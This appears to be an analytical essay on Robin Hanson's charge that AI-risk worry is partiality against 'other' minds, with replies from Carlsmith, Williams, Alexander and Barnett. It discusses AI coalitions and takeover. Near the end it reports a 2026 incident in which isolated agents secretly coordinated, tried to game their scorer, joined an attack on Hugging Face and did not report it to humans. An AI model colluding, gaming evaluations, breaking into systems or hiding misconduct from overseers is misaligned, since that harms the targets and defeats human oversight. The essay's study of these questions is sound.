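In *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* (2023), Hanson turned from the subject of loyalty to fear. He argued that the more something differs from what people know, the warier they are of it, and that something powerful, different and unknown can make the hair on their necks stand up. This wariness is often sensible, since things people don't understand are harder to predict. But evolution also strongly favours creatures that favour their descendants, even those who differ greatly from them. Children often differ from their parents more than the parents' friends do, and grandchildren may differ even more, yet people favour both.

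Hanson argued that this second tendency never developed far enough to cover AI. Few of our ancestors could do anything for descendants beyond their great-grandchildren, and until recently none could favour descendants without DNA. Evolution therefore gave people no general habit of favouring remote descendants to offset their wariness of strangers. When they hear that AIs may become very different and very capable, perhaps quickly, they feel only the wariness. Hanson added that once people are frightened enough, they hardly care how unlikely the danger is or how much warning they would get.

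A commenter on the post tested the claim about descendants with a puzzle in which some members of a species adopt infants at random from the whole population and raise them. They have more "descendants" in a loose sense, but natural selection does not favour the habit, because the infants are no more likely than others to carry it. An AI trained on the writings of millions of people resembles those infants. It takes little from any one person, so *r* in Hamilton's rule is close to zero for almost everybody. Hanson can still say that evolution gives most people no reason to oppose AI, but by the same reasoning it gives them little reason to favour AI. He needs them to have a reason to favour it when he says that evolution would have made people much friendlier to AIs if cases like this had been more common.

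Another reader pointed out that evolution also taught people to fear predators, parasites and hostile tribes. If advanced AIs behave more like these than like devoted great-great-grandchildren, the reader argued, people would be right to treat them as enemies, and the reader thought it very unlikely that AIs would behave like the grandchildren. Hanson had partly answered this in his post, writing that nobody had yet seen AIs show substantially hostile intentions and that firms test and monitor them closely. But that answer is about how dangerous AIs are, which evolutionary history cannot settle. An old, badly calibrated instinct can still respond to a real threat, as fear of snakes sometimes does.

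An explanation of why people hold a belief casts doubt on it mainly when they have no other good grounds for it. Hanson thinks people who worry about AI risk have none. In his second Quillette essay, he wrote that their main argument is merely that it is logically possible for an AI to suddenly leap in ability and suddenly turn to murder. They would say that they have offered much more, including reasons to expect that training will produce goals nobody intended. Hanson has to refute those reasons directly before his account of the instinct can cast much doubt on the worry, and if he did refute them, he would hardly need that account to show that the worry is mistaken.

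His language presupposes even more. People who fear AIs, he wrote, want to control them "via genocide, slavery, lobotomy, or mind-control", and he thought "hate" and "intolerance" were not too strong for the attitude. In the second Quillette essay he said that people who demand "aligned" AIs mean AIs that humans have totally and eternally enslaved or mind-controlled. One reader of *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* asked whether "genocide" meant killing AIs or preventing them from ever existing, which are very different acts. The word "slavery" applies only if AIs have interests that captivity harms. Hanson's use of the word assumes they will, but that is part of the ethical dispute.

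The second Quillette essay brought the evolutionary case to a wider public. Hanson remembered AI researchers discussing the subject in a different mood in earlier decades, and he guessed that recent advances had made human-level AI seem real enough to set off a primal fear of the other. People were now comparing AIs to an alien invasion. His main point was that AIs are "literally our descendants" and that fighting them for being strange would be a huge evolutionary mistake. Hanson made the charge again on 25 September 2026 in a post called *Don't Other AIs*.

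### Do the worries go together because of bias?

In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, also from May 2023, Hanson tried to show that the bias affects the actual debate. He began with a puzzling disagreement between AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. The economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock had asked both groups how likely AI was to leave fewer than 5,000 humans alive by 2100. The median expert gave 3.9 per cent and the median superforecaster 0.38 per cent. Hanson had heard a rumour that the exercise covered four risks, and that AI was the only one on which long discussion did not close the gap.

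That matched his own experience of people talking past each other, and it prompted the conversations he recorded that spring. He lists 14 conversations with 16 people. He concluded that his best "one-factor model" of the disagreement was that some people are more inclined to see AIs as other. In statistics, a one-factor model uses a single underlying quantity to explain why answers to many questions vary together. In Hanson's model, that quantity is how partial someone feels towards humans over AIs.

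He compared this with partiality about race, gender or nationality. People who feel more of it usually think worse of outsiders' abilities and motives, and believe more firmly that members of each side share an essence. He thought the beliefs of people who worry more about AI followed the same pattern. In a note added later that day, he argued that partiality must be an important force behind these beliefs, because the correlations among them would otherwise be "puzzling and hard to explain".

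But a single factual belief, that shared biology plays a large part in determining what people want, would explain much of the pattern. Someone could hold this belief without any special loyalty to humans. The table shows how far it would lead them to accept the beliefs on Hanson's list.

| Belief Hanson finds among people who worry more | Does it follow from the view about biology? |
|---|---|
| Human values will change slowly and within bounds | Yes, because biology sets the bounds |
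| Goodwill does much to keep the peace among humans | Largely, if goodwill is part of the shared biology |
| Early AIs will differ more from us and later change further | Yes, because AIs lack the biology |
| AIs will be more selfish and deceptive | Partly, because nothing guarantees them human sympathy |
| AIs will be less varied and better able to unite in revolt | No, though it might if many AIs were copies of one system |
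| AI experiences matter less, or AIs have none | Only if consciousness also depends on biology |

Partiality would explain all six beliefs at once, which is a point in its favour. The factual view explains most of them but needs extra assumptions for the rest. A correlation supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first.

The correlation is also only Hanson's impression. He chose the people he invited, and he did not score their answers or calculate how strongly their beliefs correlated. He grants in the same post that "causality can go in both directions", so seeing AIs as different can also lead people to other them. If the causation runs mainly in that direction, the attitude he calls partiality is a result of the worry and cannot explain it.

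One test would be to measure people's bias against other human groups and see whether it predicts worry about AI among people with the same factual beliefs. Another would be to give everyone the same description of a powerful system and its past behaviour, but tell half of them that it is an emulation of a human brain. Hanson reports neither test. He does quote a YouGov poll in which 46 per cent of 20,810 American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, with no meaningful difference by political party. American attitudes to immigrants do differ by party, so one might expect a gap in the poll if a general dislike of outsiders drove the fear. This evidence is weak, because Hanson thinks partiality about AI is unusually strong, and it may not vary with partiality about nations.

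Even a well-supported one-factor model would explain only why people differ, not which end of the scale is mistaken. Hanson's own views about law, human nature and AI also go together. He acknowledges that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him more tolerant of unusual styles of thought, but adds that this "doesn't obviously make me wrong". People who worry about AI can say the same about whatever inclines them to worry.

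### Would it be wrong to favour humans?

Even if Hanson is right about the psychology, it does not follow that people should give up the preference, because what evolution rewards need not be what anyone ought to value. He anticipated this objection in *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* and replied that few people who think seriously about morality would give priority to raw fear of "the other". In the *Synthesis* he added that philosophers commonly distrust an intuition when it reflects a hidden bias towards one's own group.

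That reply may be fair, but it does not rely on the difference between fertile and infertile factions. Hanson counts ethnic groups as fertile. If fertility decided which loyalties are acceptable, it would be acceptable to favour one's ethnic group but not to favour humans over AIs, which is surely not his view. His comparison with sex has the same problem. People who learn that contraception defeats the purpose sexual desire evolved for do not usually conclude that they should stop using contraception. They may feel just as free to keep a loyalty that does not help spread their genes.

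Someone may also favour humans for reasons that have little to do with belonging to the same species. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave several in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He began with a quarrel at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, where Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Alexander could imagine taking either side, depending on how the future turned out. In one future, AIs resemble smarter humans, live with us peacefully and later settle the galaxy, with their own art and philosophy, which we might not understand. In another, a paperclip-maximising AI without consciousness kills everyone and erases all record of them.

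Alexander wanted any successors to be conscious, to exist as distinct individuals, and to care about art, science and philosophy. He did not expect these features to arise by default. Music, for instance, may be an accident of how human brains work, and an AI under strong pressure to pursue one goal might have no use for it. Preferring successors with these features is not partiality, because someone with that preference would welcome an AI that had them.

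In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, the writer Matthew Barnett argues that future AIs will quite likely be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake. He argues that anyone who wants to treat them differently from a human must give a specific ethical reason beyond their not being human. Alexander's features are reasons of this kind, though they justify different treatment only of AIs that lack them. Hanson would probably add that partiality influences people's guesses about which AIs lack them, since he lists doubts about AI experience among the beliefs that accompany partiality.

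Alexander admitted that some resistance would remain even if AIs had all these features. He imagined a fleet of advanced and presumably conscious aliens coming to kill humanity and take the Earth, and he bet that even Page would side with the humans. He thought basic rights to life, liberty and property explained this, and argued that Native Americans were not racist for wanting to survive English colonists. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not seek it by force. On this view, the objection to a violent takeover would apply equally to human attackers.

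The philosopher Bernard Williams used a similar case to defend loyalty to the species in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) explains and defends his argument. Williams held that humans matter more to humans, and denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans, or anything else, matter most. He argued that critics who rely on rationality or sentience instead have to explain why those properties count. If they count because people care about them, people care about human beings too. If they count because they are better in themselves, the critics are imagining that humans are "being cheered on by the universe".

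In Williams's version, aliens who are smarter and better than us conclude that the universe would be improved by removing our prejudices, or by removing us. He thought people who rejected the human prejudice would probably suspect themselves of self-serving bias if they refused to collaborate with the aliens. Those who resisted could appeal to "loyalty to, or identity with, one's species", much as a people might defend its culture against a group that wanted to absorb it. Williams knew that such loyalties have often come with a great deal of lying and violence, but he thought this one was compatible with caring about other animals.

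If Williams is right, people can accept Hanson's psychological charge and deny that they have done anything wrong. One objection is that racists could say the same. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu argues that race could be a basic reason for a racist, just as "it's a human being" is for Williams. Grau answers that Williams was describing how prejudices have actually worked. Racists have usually offered justifications, such as supposed differences in intelligence, that turn out to be rationalisations, whereas concern for human beings is about as basic as any reason one could give for it. That difference is real, but it shows only that the attitude is deeply held, and Grau leaves open when being human should count and for how much.

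*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of College of Charleston lecture notes on the essay, discusses the remaining question of what makes some group loyalties acceptable and others not, including whether relationships or friendship might justify them. Hanson could use that answer, because AIs that grew up among humans, shared their jokes and joined their institutions might have such relationships with them. But it would not help him with an AI that only imitated those things until it no longer needed humans.

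## Carlsmith's reply: when is it right to fear a different mind? 2024 to 2026

Williams admitted that people are partial to humans and saw nothing wrong with it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, instead replies to Hanson that fear of AI need not be partiality, because some minds are dangerous. But he also thinks Hanson has noticed a real problem. The essay came out in January as part of a series about otherness and control in an age of very capable AI.

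Hanson had suggested that some people recoil from the idea of a metal mind. Carlsmith answers that this does not describe the people who worry most about AI. Yudkowsky and those who agree with him are generally willing to care about the welfare of AIs, at least happy, sentient ones, and do not mind that an AI runs on silicon. Carlsmith is less confident about everyone else. He worries that humanity will treat digital minds horribly, and he thinks people who write about AI risk pay too little attention to the tensions involved. His answer addresses only part of the charge, because someone can want AIs to be happy and still want them never to have any power.

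He also points out that some differences are good reasons for fear. Suppose Bob likes to murder people. If he gains power, you are right to protect your babies, and often right to try to stop him. Carlsmith acknowledges that people have often mistaken harmless strangers for murderous ones, but "liberal tolerance has never been a blank check". People who argue against racism and sexism usually say that the racist or sexist has missed something shared, such as common humanity or sentience, not that difference is valuable for its own sake. But anyone who argues this way also has to say who or what lacks the shared feature, because we need to explain why people may eat apples but not babies, and own laptops but not slaves.

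### What Hanson has to prove

Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's charge in three steps.

1. People worried about AI risk fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are likelier to murder everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and likelier to have values that would make the future almost worthless.
2. Neither of these beliefs is true.
3. So the extra fear of AIs is arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

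Hanson's argument depends almost entirely on the second step. If AIs are more likely than future humans to kill people, fear of them is a response to danger, not to their being outsiders. Because the step compares AIs with future humans, Hanson defends it from both sides, arguing that AIs will be more like us than people expect and that future humans will be less like us.

Even if the second step is true, the third does not quite follow, because someone can overestimate a danger from bad evidence without being partial. Hanson also needs his psychological claim that favouritism towards humans explains the mistake, which his one-factor model supports only weakly.

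### Will AIs be like us?

Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because people will build them for human roles, and he expects law and social pressure to restrain them. Carlsmith finds this "under-argued". He replies that an AI could learn to fit into the human economy without acquiring values like ours, and that the incentives that now protect humans from violence may stop working once AIs hold most of the hard power. He does not argue either point at length, so his objection is mainly that Hanson has not yet proved his case.

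Carlsmith adds that Hanson rarely says how alien is too alien. Hanson seems to expect that even unrestrained competition would produce a complex and interesting world with some legacies of the present. But a world of AIs devoted to many different office supplies would also be varied, and we might not care about the legacies.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett takes a view closer to Hanson's. He compares AIs with genetically engineered humans. He expects that such people, even if they became smarter than everyone else, would largely work within existing institutions instead of overthrowing them. He allows that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 might only be pretending to be ethical, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour will carry over to new situations. But GPT-4 had little power to abuse, so its behaviour is weak evidence about AIs that hold most of the power. In comparing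 AIs with engineered humans, Barnett also assumes that AIs will have broadly human motives, which is what Hanson has to show.

### Would AIs act together?

Barnett also commented on Carlsmith's essay that it leaves out part of Hanson's argument, the claim that AIs would not form a natural, unified coalition against humans. Smart people could in principle get together and defeat everyone else, Barnett wrote, but they do not try because they have different interests and do not think of themselves as one side. He expects future struggles for power to divide AIs in the same way.

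If he is right, AIs that plotted a violent takeover would run the risk of exposure that Grace had described. An AI trained to catch deception would also have no reason to protect a deceiver just because it was another AI. Barnett complained that stories about AI takeover often assume the opposite. In one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, "Alex" names both a single copy of an AI and the whole coalition of copies.

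A commenter, Nick K., replied that Barnett was assuming many of the AIs would be robustly aligned. If they weren't, the AIs might still not unite, but the outcome for humans could be much the same as if they did. Nick K. seems to mean that humans gain little from conflict among AIs if no side cares what happens to humans.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research.

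Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, took the incident as evidence that AIs may coordinate much better than humans, even to the point of sacrificing themselves. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, used the term "peer altruism" because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

The evidence of loyalty is weaker than those descriptions suggest. The agents shared the practical aim of tricking the program they thought would score their work. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and only 21 showed a wish to help or repay other agents. These figures rely on labels that an AI assigned and that Wijk and colleagues did not check in detail. Some of the agents that gave up their own chances had already concluded they would probably fail. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one research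 model, and earlier training to collaborate may explain some of the behaviour. The incident therefore does not show that AIs from different makers would side with one another, or that AIs feel any loyalty to AIs in general.

It does count against Barnett's point about exposure. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, but only a handful considered alerting a human, and none did. Conspirators who share an aim do not need to think of themselves as a class if none of them reports the others.

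The incident also makes it harder to assume that AIs will obey the rules of the roles people give them. The agents developed rules among themselves, including ways to veto a plan or ask others to wait, and often followed them. One agent vetoed an email to an outside researcher on ethical grounds. But these rules did not stop the agents from breaking into a company's computers. This is a small example of the danger in Hanson's case for law, which is that AIs might keep order among themselves without protecting anyone else.

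### If human values would drift anyway

Carlsmith finds the other half of Hanson's case, about value drift without AI, more interesting. He suspects that the ancient Greeks or hunter-gatherers would, after reflection, be less horrified by present-day values than Hanson thinks. But he grants Hanson's prediction for the sake of argument, and supposes that even without AI our descendants would become like paperclippers and build a world worthless by our standards.

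Hanson would take this as a reason to stop singling out AI. Carlsmith thinks anyone who wants the future to have value should conclude that the future needs more control, because human descendants now present the same problem as AIs. This concerns only whether the future will be good, and he sets aside the separate danger that AIs might kill everyone. He also wants to leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection, rather than fix today's opinions forever.

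Such control also need not involve the "lobotomy" and "mind-control" that Hanson talks about. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, a paperclipper. You divert it towards another button, which creates Bill, who believes that morality is a matter of duties and rules. You have decided who will exist, but you have not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed.

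Carlsmith warns in a note that current AI training, which does not look like creating a mind from scratch, raises much more serious worries about brainwashing. Developers adjust the same system many times, and by the later stages it may already have tendencies they are trying to remove. If it also has interests, the developers are doing something to it, and they can no longer excuse this by comparing it with Sally. A similar problem arises with humans, because schools, laws and propaganda shape people who already exist, whereas parents who choose between embryos are choosing between a Sally and a Bill.

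### The test of the ancient Greeks

Hanson also argues that because we are glad the ancient Greeks did not replace us with people more like themselves, perhaps we should show our descendants the same restraint. Carlsmith replies that almost any beings would pass this test, since nearly everyone is glad to have been created with their own values. If we accidentally created beings that wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad we had not interfered, but that would not be evidence that we were right to hold back.

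Carlsmith thinks we should ask whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they did not make our values more Greek. One traditional answer is that they would. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps we could convince him by argument that nobody is by nature someone else's property. If so, he would have made a mistake by his own standards if he had prevented later generations from abolishing slavery.

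Hanson cannot easily give this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. He seems to believe that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, and that we should copy their restraint. If so, he is advising us to let the future become something that would horrify us even on reflection, and Carlsmith asks why that would be good.

Hanson's best answer is probably his practical warning about the power that "value totalitarians" would need. That warning could be a good reason for restraint even if value drift is terrible. But it concerns the dangers of control, so someone who accepts it can still fear both AIs and distant descendants without prejudice.

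### Is partiality a fault if no values are objectively true?

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, and if careful reflection would reveal the truth, then a future that would horrify us on reflection really is horrifying. Realism would also give Hanson's ethical claim a clear standard, because favouring humans would be a mistake if human interests counted for no more than those of other minds. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on Carlsmith's essay, wanted to judge actions "from the point of view of the universe". Grilo wrote that, from this point of view, AIs killing all humans would not necessarily be bad, but would not automatically be good either.

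Like Williams, anti-realists deny that the universe has a moral point of view. On their view, partiality can be a fault only by somebody's standards, possibly the partial person's own. Many people would be ashamed to find that they favoured their own side only because it was theirs, and Hanson can still persuade them. But he cannot show that someone who still favours humans after thinking it all through has made a mistake. He can call that person intolerant, but his preference for tolerance has no more authority than that person's preference for humans.

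Everyone else has the same freedom. A reader's summary of the series, *1-page outline of Carlsmith’s otherness and control series*, raises the worry that if the only thing wrong with AIs taking control is that they are "not us", Stalin or a paperclipper could justify seizing the future in the same way. Villains can also plead self-defence, so this does not refute the reason, but it means the reason will persuade only people already on our side.

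Even if anti-realism is true, people who fear a worthless future usually have a better reason than wanting the future to match whatever they happen to value. Suppose someone offers you a pill that will make you care only about paperclips, in a world that is about to fill up with them. If you only wanted the future to match your values, you should take it. Most people would refuse, because they want joy and friendship to exist, and the pill would not supply any. AIs could have joy and friendship too, as they could the features Alexander wanted in any successor, so the preference is not partiality.

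### The same worry about other humans

Despite his objections, Carlsmith concedes that trying to control the values of future people makes him uncomfortable, and that Hanson is right to connect this with controlling the values of AIs. He thinks alignment work should prompt the same discomfort, and that people should take the danger of that kind of control seriously. His next essay, *An even deeper atheism*, adds to the discomfort by applying a standard argument about AI to other humans.

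The argument starts from Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. If a powerful AI shared all our values except our dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with one perfect experience repeated forever. More generally, two sets of values can match in familiar cases and differ wildly in extreme ones. An AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal as hard as possible will search far beyond the familiar cases. If its goal is unrelated to real value there, we should expect a world that perfectly satisfies the goal to be no better than a random arrangement of matter.

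The same reasoning applies to humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky thinks worthless. If they still held that view on reflection, they would in effect be paperclippers to Yudkowsky. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want above all to prevent suffering. The two groups have similar brains and ways of thinking, and often read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

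Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the convenient hypothesis that humans would come to agree if they all reflected for long enough. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its goals, so reflection could lead AIs to many different but consistent sets of values. Carlsmith asks which part of this argument does not apply to humans. Humans do start out with values closer to one another's than to those of AIs, but someone still has to show that they are close enough to end up agreeing.

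Someone who took this mistrust to its limit could rely only on their present self, because even a book or indigestion might change their values slightly. Carlsmith says that Yudkowsky does not hold this view, which "others" everyone, and Carlsmith himself thinks that many humans would do far better with the universe than a paperclipper would. But he thinks several of the usual assumptions about AI risk push toward this view.

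He suggests that much of the trouble comes from imagining any agent with unlimited power. People have never shared exactly the same values, and they can live together partly because checks and balances stop any of them from becoming a dictator. This brings him closer to Hanson's emphasis on law. But he does not think dividing power among many AIs is enough, because whatever is good needs at least enough power to protect itself. If the AIs are all indifferent to humans and hold nearly all the power, they may make deals among themselves that leave humans out.

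A commenter on the essay objected that adding powerful beings with different values need not make things worse for those already there. If it always did, population growth would be bad for us, since every new person has somewhat different values and reduces our share of power. The commenter doubted that anyone would be better off among 800 million people than among 8 billion, and equally doubted that 8 billion humans would be better off alone than alongside 72 billion human-level AIs. The commenter made exceptions for AIs that were warlike, stayed outside our culture, or formed a natural coalition against humans.
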